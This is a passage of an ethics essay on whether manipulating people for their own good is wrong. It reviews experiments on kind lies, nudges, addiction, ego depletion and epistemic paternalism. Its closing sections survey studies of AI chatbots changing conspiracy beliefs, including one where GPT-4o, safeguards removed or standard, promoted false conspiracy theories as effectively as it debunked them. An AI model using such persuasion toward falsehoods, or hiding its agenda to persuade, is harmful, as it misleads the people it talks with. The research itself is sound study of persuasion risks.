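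The seventh study tested this by adding a narrator. In one story, a government official denies a security threat, and the narrator told some readers that the official sincerely thought everyone would be better off not worrying. Across three such stories, the liars' moral rating rose only from 3.53 to 3.76. But readers' agreement that the liar meant well rose only from 4.18 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale. The study also had no honest official for comparison, so it isn't clear how much people would still object if they fully believed the liar meant well.

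The answers about autonomy are also puzzling. Participants didn't think a lie violated their autonomy when it got them a second ticket, although it interfered with their choice between heads and tails in exactly the same way. So they don't seem to think deception in itself damages autonomy. They seem to object when someone decides for them without knowing what they want, which has at least as much to do with consent as with autonomy. Almost anyone would have agreed to be misled about a coin in return for a second ticket.

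The sixth study supports this reading. In one of its stories, you are trying to lose weight, and your friend Jill tells you that her favourite dish at a restaurant is the salad, when it is really the double cheeseburger. People judged Jill less harshly if you had already discussed with her your wish to avoid temptation than if the subject had never come up. Across this and two similar stories, the average ratings were 4.54 and 3.99. Likewise, people would presumably judge Ben less harshly if Ana had told him that she wanted to quit.

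### Admiring kind liars and choosing honest ones

People don't necessarily want for themselves what they admire in others. In *Selective (dis)honesty*, Cantarero and Białek (2025) described two cooks who had each made a bad dish, one who takes criticism well and one who takes it badly. Participants rated a person who praised both dishes as more moral than a person who criticised both (5.21 against 4.77). They also gave a higher rating (5.06) to someone who was honest with the first cook and lied to the second than to the person who criticised both.

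Part of this advantage probably comes from how the researchers measured morality. Their scale averaged four ratings, including how empathetic and how peaceful the person seemed, and flatterers would be expected to do well on those. When participants rated simply how good each person was, the three did not differ significantly. Participants also trusted the honest critic far more than the person who praised everything (5.53 versus 3.70).

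In a second study, 584 participants chose who should assess a dish. For a dish of their own, 59% chose the honest critic, as did 64% of those choosing for an unspecified person and 52% of those choosing for someone who takes criticism badly. The share who chose the flatterer rose from 12% for the unspecified person to 22% for the sensitive one. People were therefore more willing to have others lie to someone they thought was fragile, but just over half still preferred that the person hear the truth. If Ana can handle hearing the mortality figures, Ben can't expect much support for sparing her an honest conversation.

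### Nudging people who have said no

If consent explains why people forgive some lies and not others, it should matter for nudges too. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, explained to 1,518 UK citizens what a nudge is and asked whether they would agree to one; 437 (29%) refused. The researchers then nudged everyone, including those who had refused. Participants could give up to £10 of possible survey winnings to a charity of their choice, with £2 marked as the default.

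Those who had agreed gave £4.50 on average and those who had refused gave £4.10, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then told everyone about the nudge. On scales from 0 to 10, the refusers reported about 1.3 points more resentment and 1.55 points less happiness than the others. Yet only 7% of the refusers wanted to change their donation, compared with 6% of those who had agreed. Apparently most refusers were content with the amount they gave but annoyed at how the researchers had treated them, which is roughly the complaint the respect view predicts.

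The experiment doesn't establish that ignoring a refusal causes the resentment, because people chose for themselves whether to agree or refuse. Someone who turns down a nudge probably dislikes nudges already and might resent one even if nobody had asked. The researchers matched refusers with people who had agreed and were similar in characteristics such as trust and political views, and the gaps remained. But they had no group of refusers whose wishes they respected, and the refusers may have been less happy to begin with.

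The nudge also raised money for charity, so it wasn't benevolent manipulation. People might be more forgiving of a nudge that helps them save for their own retirement, or they might find it more patronising. And the researchers measured unhappiness only after revealing the nudge, whereas Ana never finds out what Ben did.

### Healthy eating and hidden influence

In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) asked Americans to imagine a phone app that gets them to eat better. In one version, the app flashes subliminal pictures of healthy food. In another, it sends text messages with reasons for eating healthily. The local health centre that recommends the app is either one whose aims participants know they share or one they have never used.

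The 428 respondents analysed found text messages giving reasons less manipulative, less objectionable and more welcome than subliminal pictures. They also reacted better to the familiar health centre. They found pictures from the familiar centre somewhat less objectionable than reasons from the unfamiliar one, but not less manipulative. So people can recognise something as manipulation and mind it less because of who is behind it. This fits Greenspan's idea that the wrong depends on the terms of a relationship. It also suggests that some people would forgive Ben because he is Ana's brother.

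But the effect of trust has limits. In a parallel story about voting, people minded somewhat more when a close friend swayed their vote without giving reasons than when an acquaintance swayed it by giving reasons. In a follow-up, the researchers separated knowing the influencer well from sharing the influencer's worldview, and the shared worldview mattered at least as much. This is less encouraging for Ben, because he knows his sister well but disagrees with her about whether smoking is worth the risk.

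Niker and colleagues asked people only how manipulative, objectionable and welcome each influence was, but they interpret the results as showing what ordinary people think autonomy is. Someone who thinks subliminal pictures are insulting would give the same answers as someone who thinks they damage self-government, so the results don't favour the autonomy view over the respect view.

Flashing pictures and text messages differ in many ways, so people may have disliked something other than the hidden influence. Petrescu, Hollands and colleagues (2016), in *Public Acceptability in the UK and USA of Nudging to Reduce Obesity*, avoided this problem by changing only how they described the policies. They surveyed about 1,100 people in each country about government policies to reduce the consumption of sugary drinks. Some participants read that the policies would work without people being aware of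 it, others read that they would work through conscious processes, and a third group read no explanation. The descriptions made no significant difference to how acceptable people found any of the policies.

After weighting the answers to match each country's population, the researchers found these levels of acceptance:

| Policy | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 85% | 87% |
| Moving drinks to a different shelf | 68% | 64% |
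| Smaller portions | 59% | 51% |
| Differently shaped containers | 53% | 52% |
| Tax | 45% | 41% |

After education, a tax is the most open way to discourage people from buying sugary drinks, but it is less popular than moving the drinks to another shelf. People seem to care about what a policy costs them as well as whether it is hidden. The best predictor of whether someone accepted a policy was whether they thought it would work, as a defender of the harm view would hope. But Petrescu and colleagues point out that people may persuade themselves a policy is useless because they dislike it.

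Respondents also said whether they supported a policy, which is a judgment on balance. A critic can therefore accept every number in the table and still think nudges are pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a moral reason against them that other reasons can outweigh.

### What opinions can settle

Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen explain in *Experimental Philosophy* that philosophers who run experiments often study what laypeople think about philosophically interesting concepts. But a majority can be wrong about morality. Ana could have a legitimate complaint even if 90% of people thought Ben did nothing wrong.

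But philosophers who reject the harm view because most people find it implausible are relying on a claim that experiments can test. So far the evidence supports that claim fairly well for lies, since people think less of liars even when their lies do no harm. Experiments can also help explain why people react as they do. If people objected to Ben only because they doubted his motives, their objection would be poor evidence against a view about what well-meaning people may do. The results so far suggest that those doubts explain a lot of the objection, but probably not all of it.

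On some views, people's attitudes help determine whether manipulating them is wrong, as well as providing evidence about it. If manipulation wrongs people because they haven't consented to it, then the 71% who agreed to a nudge gave the researchers permission that the other 29% withheld. A majority can't give that permission on behalf of the minority. Even if most smokers would welcome a scare from their brother, Ben couldn't assume Ana's agreement.

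The larger difficulty is that the most detailed experiments are about lies, and Ben told none. Participants who catch a Sender in a lie may be objecting to the lie itself, and might be more lenient about carefully selected truths. They might be more lenient still about nagging or guilt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among the things people ordinarily call manipulation. The encyclopedia adds that making someone feel guilty may not count as manipulation if that person wants to do something seriously immoral. If ordinary speakers agree, calling an influence manipulative is partly a way of disapproving of it. That makes surveys hard to interpret, because people asked whether an influence is manipulative may partly be judging whether it is wrong.

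Researchers can learn more about the ordinary concept of manipulation by asking people for their own examples. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* reports examples from 961 participants of 46 nationalities, who described occasions when they suspected that someone had manipulated them unconsciously. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) calls for more research on the ordinary concept, including which philosophical definition matches it best. Lupoli and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments with misleading omissions in place of lies. This would be especially useful for judging Ben, who misled Ana mainly by leaving out the smokers who lived to be ninety.

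## Manipulating someone out of bias, addiction or weakness of will

People were more willing to forgive Jill's lie about the cheeseburger if you had told her that you wanted to avoid temptation. Perhaps they thought she was helping you do what you had already decided. The stakes are higher in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's case of Tonya, whom Irving manipulates into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. The entry doesn't say how he does it. Suppose he makes her feel guilty towards the friends who helped her move out, though he knows they wouldn't blame her for going back.

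It is hard to believe that Irving should have let Tonya go back rather than guilt-trip her. But if reminding her why she left would have kept her away just as surely, he should have done that instead. The autonomy view has trouble explaining both judgments. If manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, and Irving's guilt trip protects a decision Tonya made autonomously, then there is nothing wrong with the guilt trip and he has no reason to prefer the reminder.

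A defender of the autonomy view could accept this and say that Irving did nothing wrong, not even pro tanto. That position is consistent, but it implies that there is no moral difference between choosing an honest reminder and choosing a guilt trip. This is as hard to believe as what defenders of the harm view had to say, that there was no moral difference between Ben's using figures and his using stories.

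The compromise that excused the teacher's trick, a short-term loss of autonomy for a long-term gain, fits both judgments, since Irving undermines Tonya's autonomy for an evening and protects it for years. But this works only if Tonya has some autonomy that evening for Irving to damage. If loneliness is about to drive her to act against her own decision, she may not be governing herself. The compromise also justifies too much, because it depends on the gain in autonomy and not on whether Tonya had decided to leave. Irving could do the same to a woman who had never thought of leaving, as long as leaving would make her freer.

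Someone who treats autonomy as a constraint can say that Irving mustn't undermine Tonya's autonomy even to give her more of it later. But then they will struggle to explain why he did the right thing. Perhaps the constraint can be outweighed when somebody is in physical danger, but it would be odd if Tonya's safety could outweigh it and her freedom couldn't. On that view, if her partner were domineering but never violent, Irving would have to let her go back.

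Barilan discusses Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can't follow the Sirens. If they had tied him up without being asked, Barilan says, the act would not have been autonomous. Tonya made a resolution, but she never asked anyone to make her keep it.

### Setting one bias against another

Irving would be easier to defend if Tonya's trouble were a quirk of reasoning that she would disown. Psychologists have found many such quirks, including hyperbolic discounting, which Moles (2015) mentions in *Nudging for Liberals*. This is the tendency to be much more impatient about close rewards than about distant ones. On the usual formula, a person values a reward at its amount divided by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Someone whose k is 1 per month values £100 today at 100 and £150 in a month at 75, so she takes the £100. If both rewards are a year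 further off, she values them at about 7.7 and 10.7, so she would rather wait for the £150. Someone like this repeatedly plans to save but fails to do it when the time comes.

Impatience can stop people from saving for retirement. An employer can counter it with another bias, the tendency to stick with whatever happens if you do nothing. If the employer enrols everyone in the pension plan automatically, inertia keeps them saving.

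Moles distinguishes improving a person's choice by improving her reasoning from just making sure that the result matches what she prefers. Automatic enrolment does the second. The worker saves more, but she is as impatient as ever, and the employer is now relying on her inertia too. Moles thinks this needn't be disrespectful, because the employer isn't judging any worker to be worse than others at running her life, and because nudges are easy to resist. That defence doesn't help Ben much, because he singled out his sister, and she can't opt out of a fear the way a worker can opt out of enrolment.

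Cancelling a bias also makes sense only if the person has an underlying preference that the bias is distorting, and often she may not. In Moles's example, people who prefer a free holiday in Rome to one in Paris might switch to Paris when someone adds a third option, Paris without coffee. A travel agent who wanted to restore their real preference would have to decide which one that was. The saver is a better case. With the numbers above, she prefers the £150 until the smaller sum is less than a month away, so there is some reason to treat the patient preference as hers. But somebody still has to choose between her earlier and later preferences, and pension planners nearly always choose the patient one.

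Sometimes a company is already exploiting the bias. Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, describes a Californian advertisement in which a glamorous man lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman approaches. The cigarette wilts, and she walks away. The voiceover calls cigarettes a leading cause of impotence, which doesn't mean that smokers are likely to become impotent. Wilkinson thinks the advertisement is arguably manipulative, but points out that tobacco companies had spent years presenting smoking as manly and sexy. He calls the advertisement counter-manipulation, and contrasts it with using maternal guilt to get women to attend breast screening, since as far as he knows nobody has manipulated them into staying away.

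Counter-manipulation might work by freeing people from the first manipulator. The joke about the wilting cigarette could make a smoker notice that there is another side to the story, or distrust advertisements generally, which would leave him more autonomous than before. Or it might replace one manipulator with another, so that he throws away his cigarettes because he is certain he will become impotent. Wilkinson argues that even this can be justified, because the smoker was already under someone else's control, so he is no less autonomous than before, and he is healthier.

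Wilkinson adds that freeing the smoker must not have been an option, that the health he gains must be worth more to him than what he gives up, and that the campaign's methods must be no worse than its opponents'. For example, a tobacco advertisement that shows a cowboy doesn't justify lying about disease. It also matters whether smokers would have come to their senses if left alone, which Wilkinson supposes nobody knows.

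The argument works best for a single smoker whom an advertiser has already fooled. A television campaign also reaches men who never cared about cowboys and smoke because they like it, and it manipulates them without replacing an earlier manipulation. Ana may be one of these smokers. Wilkinson is tempted to think that the second manipulator fails to respect even the man who was fooled, though he thinks the gain in health might override this. Similarly, if a stranger has lied to you about the way to the station, that doesn't entitle a second stranger to lie to you, even if his lie happens to send you to your train.

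### Whether a craving is the addict's own will

Besides discounting the future, many smokers crave cigarettes, and thwarting a craving may not thwart the person who has it. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has the same craving but doesn't care whether he acts on it, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Frankfurt also imagined a willing addict, whom a Pomona College course page describes as delighted by his condition.

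Suppose a friend keeps the unwilling addict talking until his dealer has gone home. She has defeated a desire he wanted defeated, so it would be strange to say she overruled him. If she played the same trick on the willing addict, she would overrule him completely. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, says that both addicts lack control over what they do but differ in how far their actions express their selves. The wanton has no view about his craving, so the friend would have none to support or override.

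Still, the friend hasn't made the unwilling addict free. In a passage quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, Frankfurt says that a person lacks freedom of the will if his will matches what he wants it to be only by "happy chance" and not by his own doing. The addict stayed clean that night because his friend kept him talking. So the name "autonomy-restoring manipulation" often overstates what the manipulation does. It may get an addict what an autonomous person in his position would have got, without making him any better at getting it for himself.

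Real addicts are also harder to classify. Levy argues in *How Addicts Lose Control* that addicts lose control over the mental states behind their behaviour, which shift when something reminds them of the drug. They keep control over the behaviour itself, which is usually a sensible way of getting drugs. On this account, a smoker at breakfast may sincerely want to quit, then sincerely want to smoke when she passes the tobacconist. Savulescu and Foddy go further in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, holding that addictive desires are just strong ordinary appetites and that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. If they're right, Ben can't assume that Ana's craving isn't really her own.

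If Levy is right, there is a gentler way to help someone who has said she wants to quit. Ben could walk Ana home by a street without a tobacconist. Even if he doesn't tell her why, he isn't relying on her ignorance, because the detour would work just as well if she knew. Levy adds in *Autonomy, responsibility and the oscillation of preference* that addicts respond to fairly ordinary incentives, so Ben could also bet her £50 that she won't last until Easter. He would have no excuse for the horror stories until he had tried something like that.

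### Weakness of will and tired self-control

If Ana has resolved to quit but is slipping, more arguments may not help, because she already accepts that she shouldn't smoke.

In a 2014 essay, Cholbi tried to explain weakness of will by ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a limited resource that runs down with use. Brooks (2017) sets out the argument in *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*. A shopper has decided to avoid chocolate and cigarettes. After an hour of comparing prices and ingredients, he buys both at the checkout, where the shop has put them within reach. Nobody has lied or even spoken to him. Cholbi calls this ambient manipulation because the shop manipulates him by arranging his surroundings and the order of his choices. Because the shopper is tired, his desires keep him from recognising and acting on his considered judgment.

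A shop could use the same idea kindly, by moving the cigarettes to a counter that customers pass before they get tired. Ben could also use it, by waiting until Ana was worn out and then nagging her to throw the packet away. She would then do what she thinks best, but only because she was too tired to resist her brother. Ben would get the right result without really respecting her judgment.

Psychologists have had trouble finding the effect, however. A 2010 analysis of earlier experiments put it at d = 0.62. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 67% of the time, a person who has just exercised self-control would do worse on the next task than a person who hasn't. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, which is close to zero. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected to the tiring task these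 laboratories used. Their participants crossed out the letter e according to complicated rules, whereas participants in the original version first got used to crossing out every e and then had to resist the habit.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, restored the habit-forming step. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out letters and then worked on puzzles, some of them impossible, until they gave up. In 16 others, they wrote a story without using the letters A or N and then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. Among 3,531 people, the effect was 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of around 0.3. These results excluded 30% of the participants under rules set in advance. With everyone included,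 the effect was 0.08 and significant. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, replied that the test doesn't settle the question. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), a separate project with 12 laboratories, found a small but significant effect of 0.10.

The newest large study supports the theory more than earlier ones did. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, gave 2,078 people a demanding task that lasted 30 to 40 minutes and found effects of 0.31 to 0.35. With effects of that size, a tired person would do worse than a rested one about 59% of the time. They think earlier tasks weren't intense enough. The problem can't just be that those tasks were too easy, since people in the study by Vohs and colleagues found it far harder to write without the letters A and N than to write normally,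 and the effect there was 0.01. But they wrote for only five minutes, while Cholbi's shopper has been shopping for an hour.

So people's self-control probably does weaken after long effort, but only modestly. Brooks also points out that the experiments didn't check what participants judged it best to do, so they don't show that tired people act against their judgment. And a shopper who gives in at the checkout may be showing a weak-willed character rather than departing from a strong one. Weakness of will is still real, and people knew about it long before these experiments. But Ben can't conclude that what Ana chooses at ten in the evening isn't really her choice just because it's late.

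### Evidence, alternatives and lasting effects

A defender of Irving will probably require that Irving have good evidence of Tonya's settled judgment, that no honest method be available, and that the effect wear off.

The evidence needs to show that Tonya is backsliding and hasn't changed her mind, since the two can look the same from outside. If her partner had merely been unfaithful and she had slowly come to forgive him, going back might be the more considered decision. Abuse makes this less likely, but Irving would usually have to ask her to find out, and then he would already be starting to reason with her. The best evidence is a request like Odysseus's, made in advance by someone who foresees that she will later say the opposite.

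The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Arguments may be useless against weakness of will, but there are plenty of other honest methods. Irving could offer Tonya his spare room, sit up with her, or read her the list of reasons she wrote when she left.

As for the effect, a pang of guilt that gets Tonya through a bad night leaves her free to think in the morning. It would be much worse if Irving made her doubt her own judgment so that she relied on his, which is another tactic on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list. She would stay away, but she'd be less able to run her life afterwards, and people whose partners have abused them may already have been made to doubt themselves a good deal. Temptation also tends to come back. If Irving needs a new trick every Friday, the effect of each may be temporary, but together they amount to managing her. Smokers can be tempted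 for years, so this condition is easier to satisfy for Tonya than for Ana.

### Calling a disliked choice a weakness

Someone who wants to interfere can nearly always describe the other person as biased, addicted or weak-willed. In the original case, Ana had thought about smoking and decided to carry on. Without learning anything new about her, Ben could say that she gives too little weight to the future, that she smokes only because she is addicted, or that deep down she agrees with him but can't face quitting.

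White argues that the temptation is so strong because we expect people who decide for themselves to look after their own interests, so when they don't, we suspect that something has gone wrong in how they decide. White suggests that doctors should say openly that they want to benefit their patients, so that they have to justify interfering. Ben could likewise admit that he scared Ana because he wants her to live. That would be more honest than saying he had rescued her real self from a craving, and it would leave her able to argue with him.

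Barilan agrees that charity and humility should make us slow to call other people's choices irrational, but thinks that when someone confesses she is ashamed of what she keeps doing, it would be cruel to insist that she must have her reasons. Barilan still holds that forcibly stopping a competent person from irrationally harming herself offends against her dignity, though it doesn't disrespect her autonomy. If the same is true of manipulation, what Ben did would be open to objection even if his diagnosis were correct.

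Ben can check his diagnosis by asking whether he would make it if he liked Ana's choice. He would have been delighted if she had given up smoking overnight because a bad cough frightened her, even though she would have been acting on impulse, against a decision she had thought about.

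## Manipulating someone out of a false belief

So far Ana has known the risks of smoking. Suppose instead she believes that the link with lung cancer is a hoax that doctors and governments invented to control people. Ben now wants to correct a factual mistake, so he no longer needs a theory about her cravings or willpower.

Manipulation seems easier to defend when it corrects a false belief. Reasoning about facts aims at truth, so if Ben tricks Ana into a true belief, she ends up believing what good reasoning would have led her to believe. On Noggle's 1996 account, he may not even be manipulating her, because he is moving her belief closer to what it ideally should be. Anyone who objects that he has damaged her ability to reason has to explain how leading her to a true belief could do that.

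Having a true belief is different from being able to work it out yourself. A pupil who copies the right answer from her neighbour gets no better at arithmetic. But if she were calculating a dose of medicine, you might be glad she copied.

### Keeping evidence from juries

Philosophers call this kind of interference epistemic paternalism. As Breakey (2023) explains in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Alvin Goldman applied the term in 1991 to people who control information and use their own judgment, rather than the audience's, to improve what the audience believes. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's definition has three parts, much like Dworkin's definition of paternalism: the paternalist interferes with how someone conducts an inquiry, doesn't consult her, and interferes in order to improve her beliefs.

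The standard example is a court that stops jurors from hearing about a defendant's past misconduct. Suppose the rest of the evidence makes it 20% likely that he is guilty, and an old burglary conviction should raise this to 33%. If the jurors treat the conviction as evidence ten times as strong as it is, they will put the probability at 83%. If they never hear about it, they will stay at 20%, which is closer to the correct figure.

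So hiding a truth can make people's beliefs more accurate. But the example supports Ben less than it seems to. Courts tell jurors that some kinds of evidence are excluded, whereas Ben hasn't told Ana that he is hiding anything. Most jurors would presumably agree to the exclusion, since they want to reach the right verdict. The rule also protects the defendant at least as much as it helps the jurors, so it isn't clearly paternalistic.

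Ahlstrom-Vij argues that epistemic paternalism needn't threaten autonomy. He relies on Raz's remark that paternalism doesn't interfere with autonomy in matters everyone values only as a means to something else. Jurors want true beliefs about guilt for the sake of justice, and drug researchers want them about safety for the sake of patients. Breakey replies that what counts is how the person herself values the inquiry, and that people do value thinking things through for themselves.

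This surely varies with the subject. If Ana wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous, she probably just wants the right answer. But if she takes pride in seeing through official stories, working out the truth about tobacco for herself may matter a great deal to her, even though she does it badly.

### Leaving out a true fact

Suppose Ben tries to persuade Ana without horror stories. He takes her through the main studies, honestly and at length. He knows that Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, publicly doubted that smoking causes lung cancer. Ana would give this far too much weight, so Ben never mentions Fisher.

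Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and it has five conditions. Ben aims to persuade Ana of something. He thinks it is true and well supported. He knows a true fact that she might take as important evidence against it. He deliberately leaves that fact out because he fears it would mislead her. She has no compelling reason to expect the omission. This is rational because he gives her sound arguments for what he believes, and manipulative because he controls what she knows so that she reaches the conclusion he wants.

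The conditions permit a lot of one-sided argument. Everybody expects lawyers and salespeople to leave things out. Someone with five minutes to speak can spend them on the strongest points. If Ana already knew about Fisher, she could bring him up herself. A scientist needn't mention every pseudoscientific theory, because people can expect her to stick to science.

When all five conditions hold, Breakey gives three reasons to consider the manipulation wrong. First, Ana hasn't consented to it, and it would stop working if Ben announced it. Second, it fails to engage with her as someone who can weigh evidence. Third, it usurps her control over her own life. Even if Ben reasons much better than she does, his reasoning is for running his own life, not hers. Breakey classes all three as matters of autonomy, but the first two would apply even if Ana went on believing in the hoax, so they fit the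 respect view at least as well.

Breakey allows that rare, urgent cases with very high stakes may be exceptions, but denies that good results ordinarily justify manipulation. The philosopher Stephen John is more permissive, arguing that laypeople have an idealised picture of science, so when they learn about normal practices, such as leaving out some data sets, they wrongly conclude that climate scientists are cheating. On this view, scientists have reason to hide how their work is done. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as tools, and cites John's own point that hiding these practices can strengthen the idealised picture, which makes people more likely to repeat the mistake.

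That seems right about a whole scientific community, which has years to explain itself. A single conversation is a harder case, because there may not be another chance to explain. But Ben could tell Ana about Fisher and then explain why later evidence went against him. This might take ten minutes, and it is hard to see what would justify keeping quiet about Fisher unless Ben has good reason to think the explanation would fail.

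### Truth, justification and understanding

How much Ben's silence matters also depends on whether he wants Ana to have a true belief, a justified belief, or an understanding of the matter. Her belief is true if she thinks that smoking causes cancer, even if she got the idea from a jingle. It is justified if she has good grounds for it, such as the word of a doctor she has reason to trust. She understands the matter if she can see how the evidence fits together, including what Fisher's objection was and why it fails.

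Manipulators can easily produce true beliefs, and sometimes justified ones, since Ana may have excellent grounds for believing Ben's account of the studies. Producing understanding while hiding part of the case is much harder. Breakey notes that the resulting belief is vulnerable because the suppressed evidence may turn up later. David Godden, whom Breakey cites, says manipulation can improve a person's epistemic situation while worsening her epistemic agency.

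However, a lack of understanding can't be the whole complaint. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer couldn't say how scientists ruled out other explanations. They trust their doctors, and the doctors don't wrong them by being brief. If Ana had asked Ben for the short version, he could have left Fisher out without wronging her. But he may not choose which parts she hears and let her think she has heard the whole story.

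### Nudges that give reasons

In 2017 Neil Levy defended "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, Ana might dismiss anything a health official tells her but listen to a friend who distrusts officials as much as she does. Ben could ask that friend to explain the studies to her. He would be choosing the friend for their influence on Ana, but she would then consider evidence she would otherwise have ignored. Levy argues that nudges like this needn't bypass our capacity to deliberate, because the mechanisms they rely on are part of that capacity.

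In 2019 Levy extended the argument to many ordinary nudges, which he thinks give people reasons. An employer who enrols everyone in a pension plan implicitly recommends it, and a recommendation from someone who probably knows about pensions is a reason to stay in.

One objection is that the recommendation may be insincere. Shopkeepers who put cigarettes by the till also draw customers' attention to them, but not because they think customers should smoke. The narrowed lane lines on a sharp bend are worse, since they give drivers evidence about their speed that the road authority knows is misleading.

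Another objection is that a nudge can give people a reason without that reason being what influences them. Suppose the employer admits that a coin toss decided the default. If workers stay enrolled anyway, out of inertia, the recommendation can't be what kept them there. Breakey also takes up Evan Riley's worry that people who rely on nudges may neglect to help others develop their own critical reasoning. Riley regards this neglect as an injustice when the others belong to a marginalised group.

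Levy's argument is convincing about the sceptical friend, as long as the friend means what she says. Ana can question her and reject her answers. But the argument doesn't excuse Ben's silence about Fisher, which withholds evidence from Ana without making her any more responsive to the evidence she still has.

### Whether facts are enough

All this would matter less if plain evidence could change Ana's mind. Many psychologists have doubted that it can, because they think conspiracy theories meet psychological needs, such as control or certainty, and so believers will resist any facts.

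Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated how sure they were from 0 to 100. They then spent about eight minutes in a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue against each person's theory and answer the evidence they had given. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

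In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In a second, larger study, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers followed up with people from the first study after ten days and again after two months, and the effect hadn't significantly faded. But most people still leaned towards their theory. In the first study, 27.4% of the treatment group dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

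These figures are from the original publication. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the publisher of *Science*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and still show a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

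The model seems to have persuaded people mostly with facts. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims checked as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. But the first experiments couldn't show whether the model persuaded people by presenting evidence well or by flattering them skilfully. In *Just the facts*, researchers varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and the persuasive effect persisted through most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) sum up such experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* and identify relevant facts and evidence as the key ingredient.

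The messenger seems to matter less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) that the conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it. But an apparent agenda does put people off. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who were led to see the model as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. This gives a manipulator a motive to hide his agenda.

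Tailoring arguments to people's values hasn't clearly made the arguments more effective. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Some had AI conversations tailored to the information behind their belief, and others had ones tailored to their values. Both kinds worked, with no significant difference between them. The AI checked facts in both, so the result doesn't show that an appeal to values would work alone.

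New conspiracy theories are a harder test, because few facts about them are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025. In each case, conversations about the conspiracy theories reduced belief by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else. They also reduced belief more than a fixed list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk. So facts seem to work better when someone uses them to answer your particular reasons for believing.

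The model also changed its approach when it had less evidence. In the Trump conversations it argued from facts and logic less than it had about older conspiracies. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. None of this need be manipulative, since waiting for evidence is good advice. But in the Kirk conversations it put more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories do. The researchers' example is the remark that unfounded theories disrespect "the victims and their families". That may be a reason to keep a theory to yourself, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false. If this tactic changed anyone's belief, it did so by appealing to their feelings, as Ben's horror stories did. The researchers recorded which tactics the model used but didn't test which worked, so this one may have changed nobody's belief.

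The evidence about lasting effects is mixed too. Two months after the first Trump experiment, and after another apparent attempt on Trump's life, people who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, 872 participants answered questions about a later attack on a church in Michigan. The conversation made no significant difference to their beliefs about that attack, but those who had been through it scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

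Even so, Ben can't assume that no evidence would change Ana's mind. People usually conclude this about someone after a few frustrating arguments, in which they may not have known enough to answer the other person's points.

### When the same method spreads falsehoods

A conversation full of facts might still be manipulative if the same method would have convinced someone of a falsehood just as well. Ben's horror stories had this defect because they would have frightened Ana even if cigarettes were much safer.

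Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked into this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told an AI model to argue either for the theory or against it. The first three experiments used versions of the OpenAI model GPT-4o and produced these average changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100:

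| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, although about 91% of the theories were false. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and rated the model as more collaborative when it argued for them. So if Ana thanked Ben for a helpful talk, that would be poor evidence that he had been honest with her.

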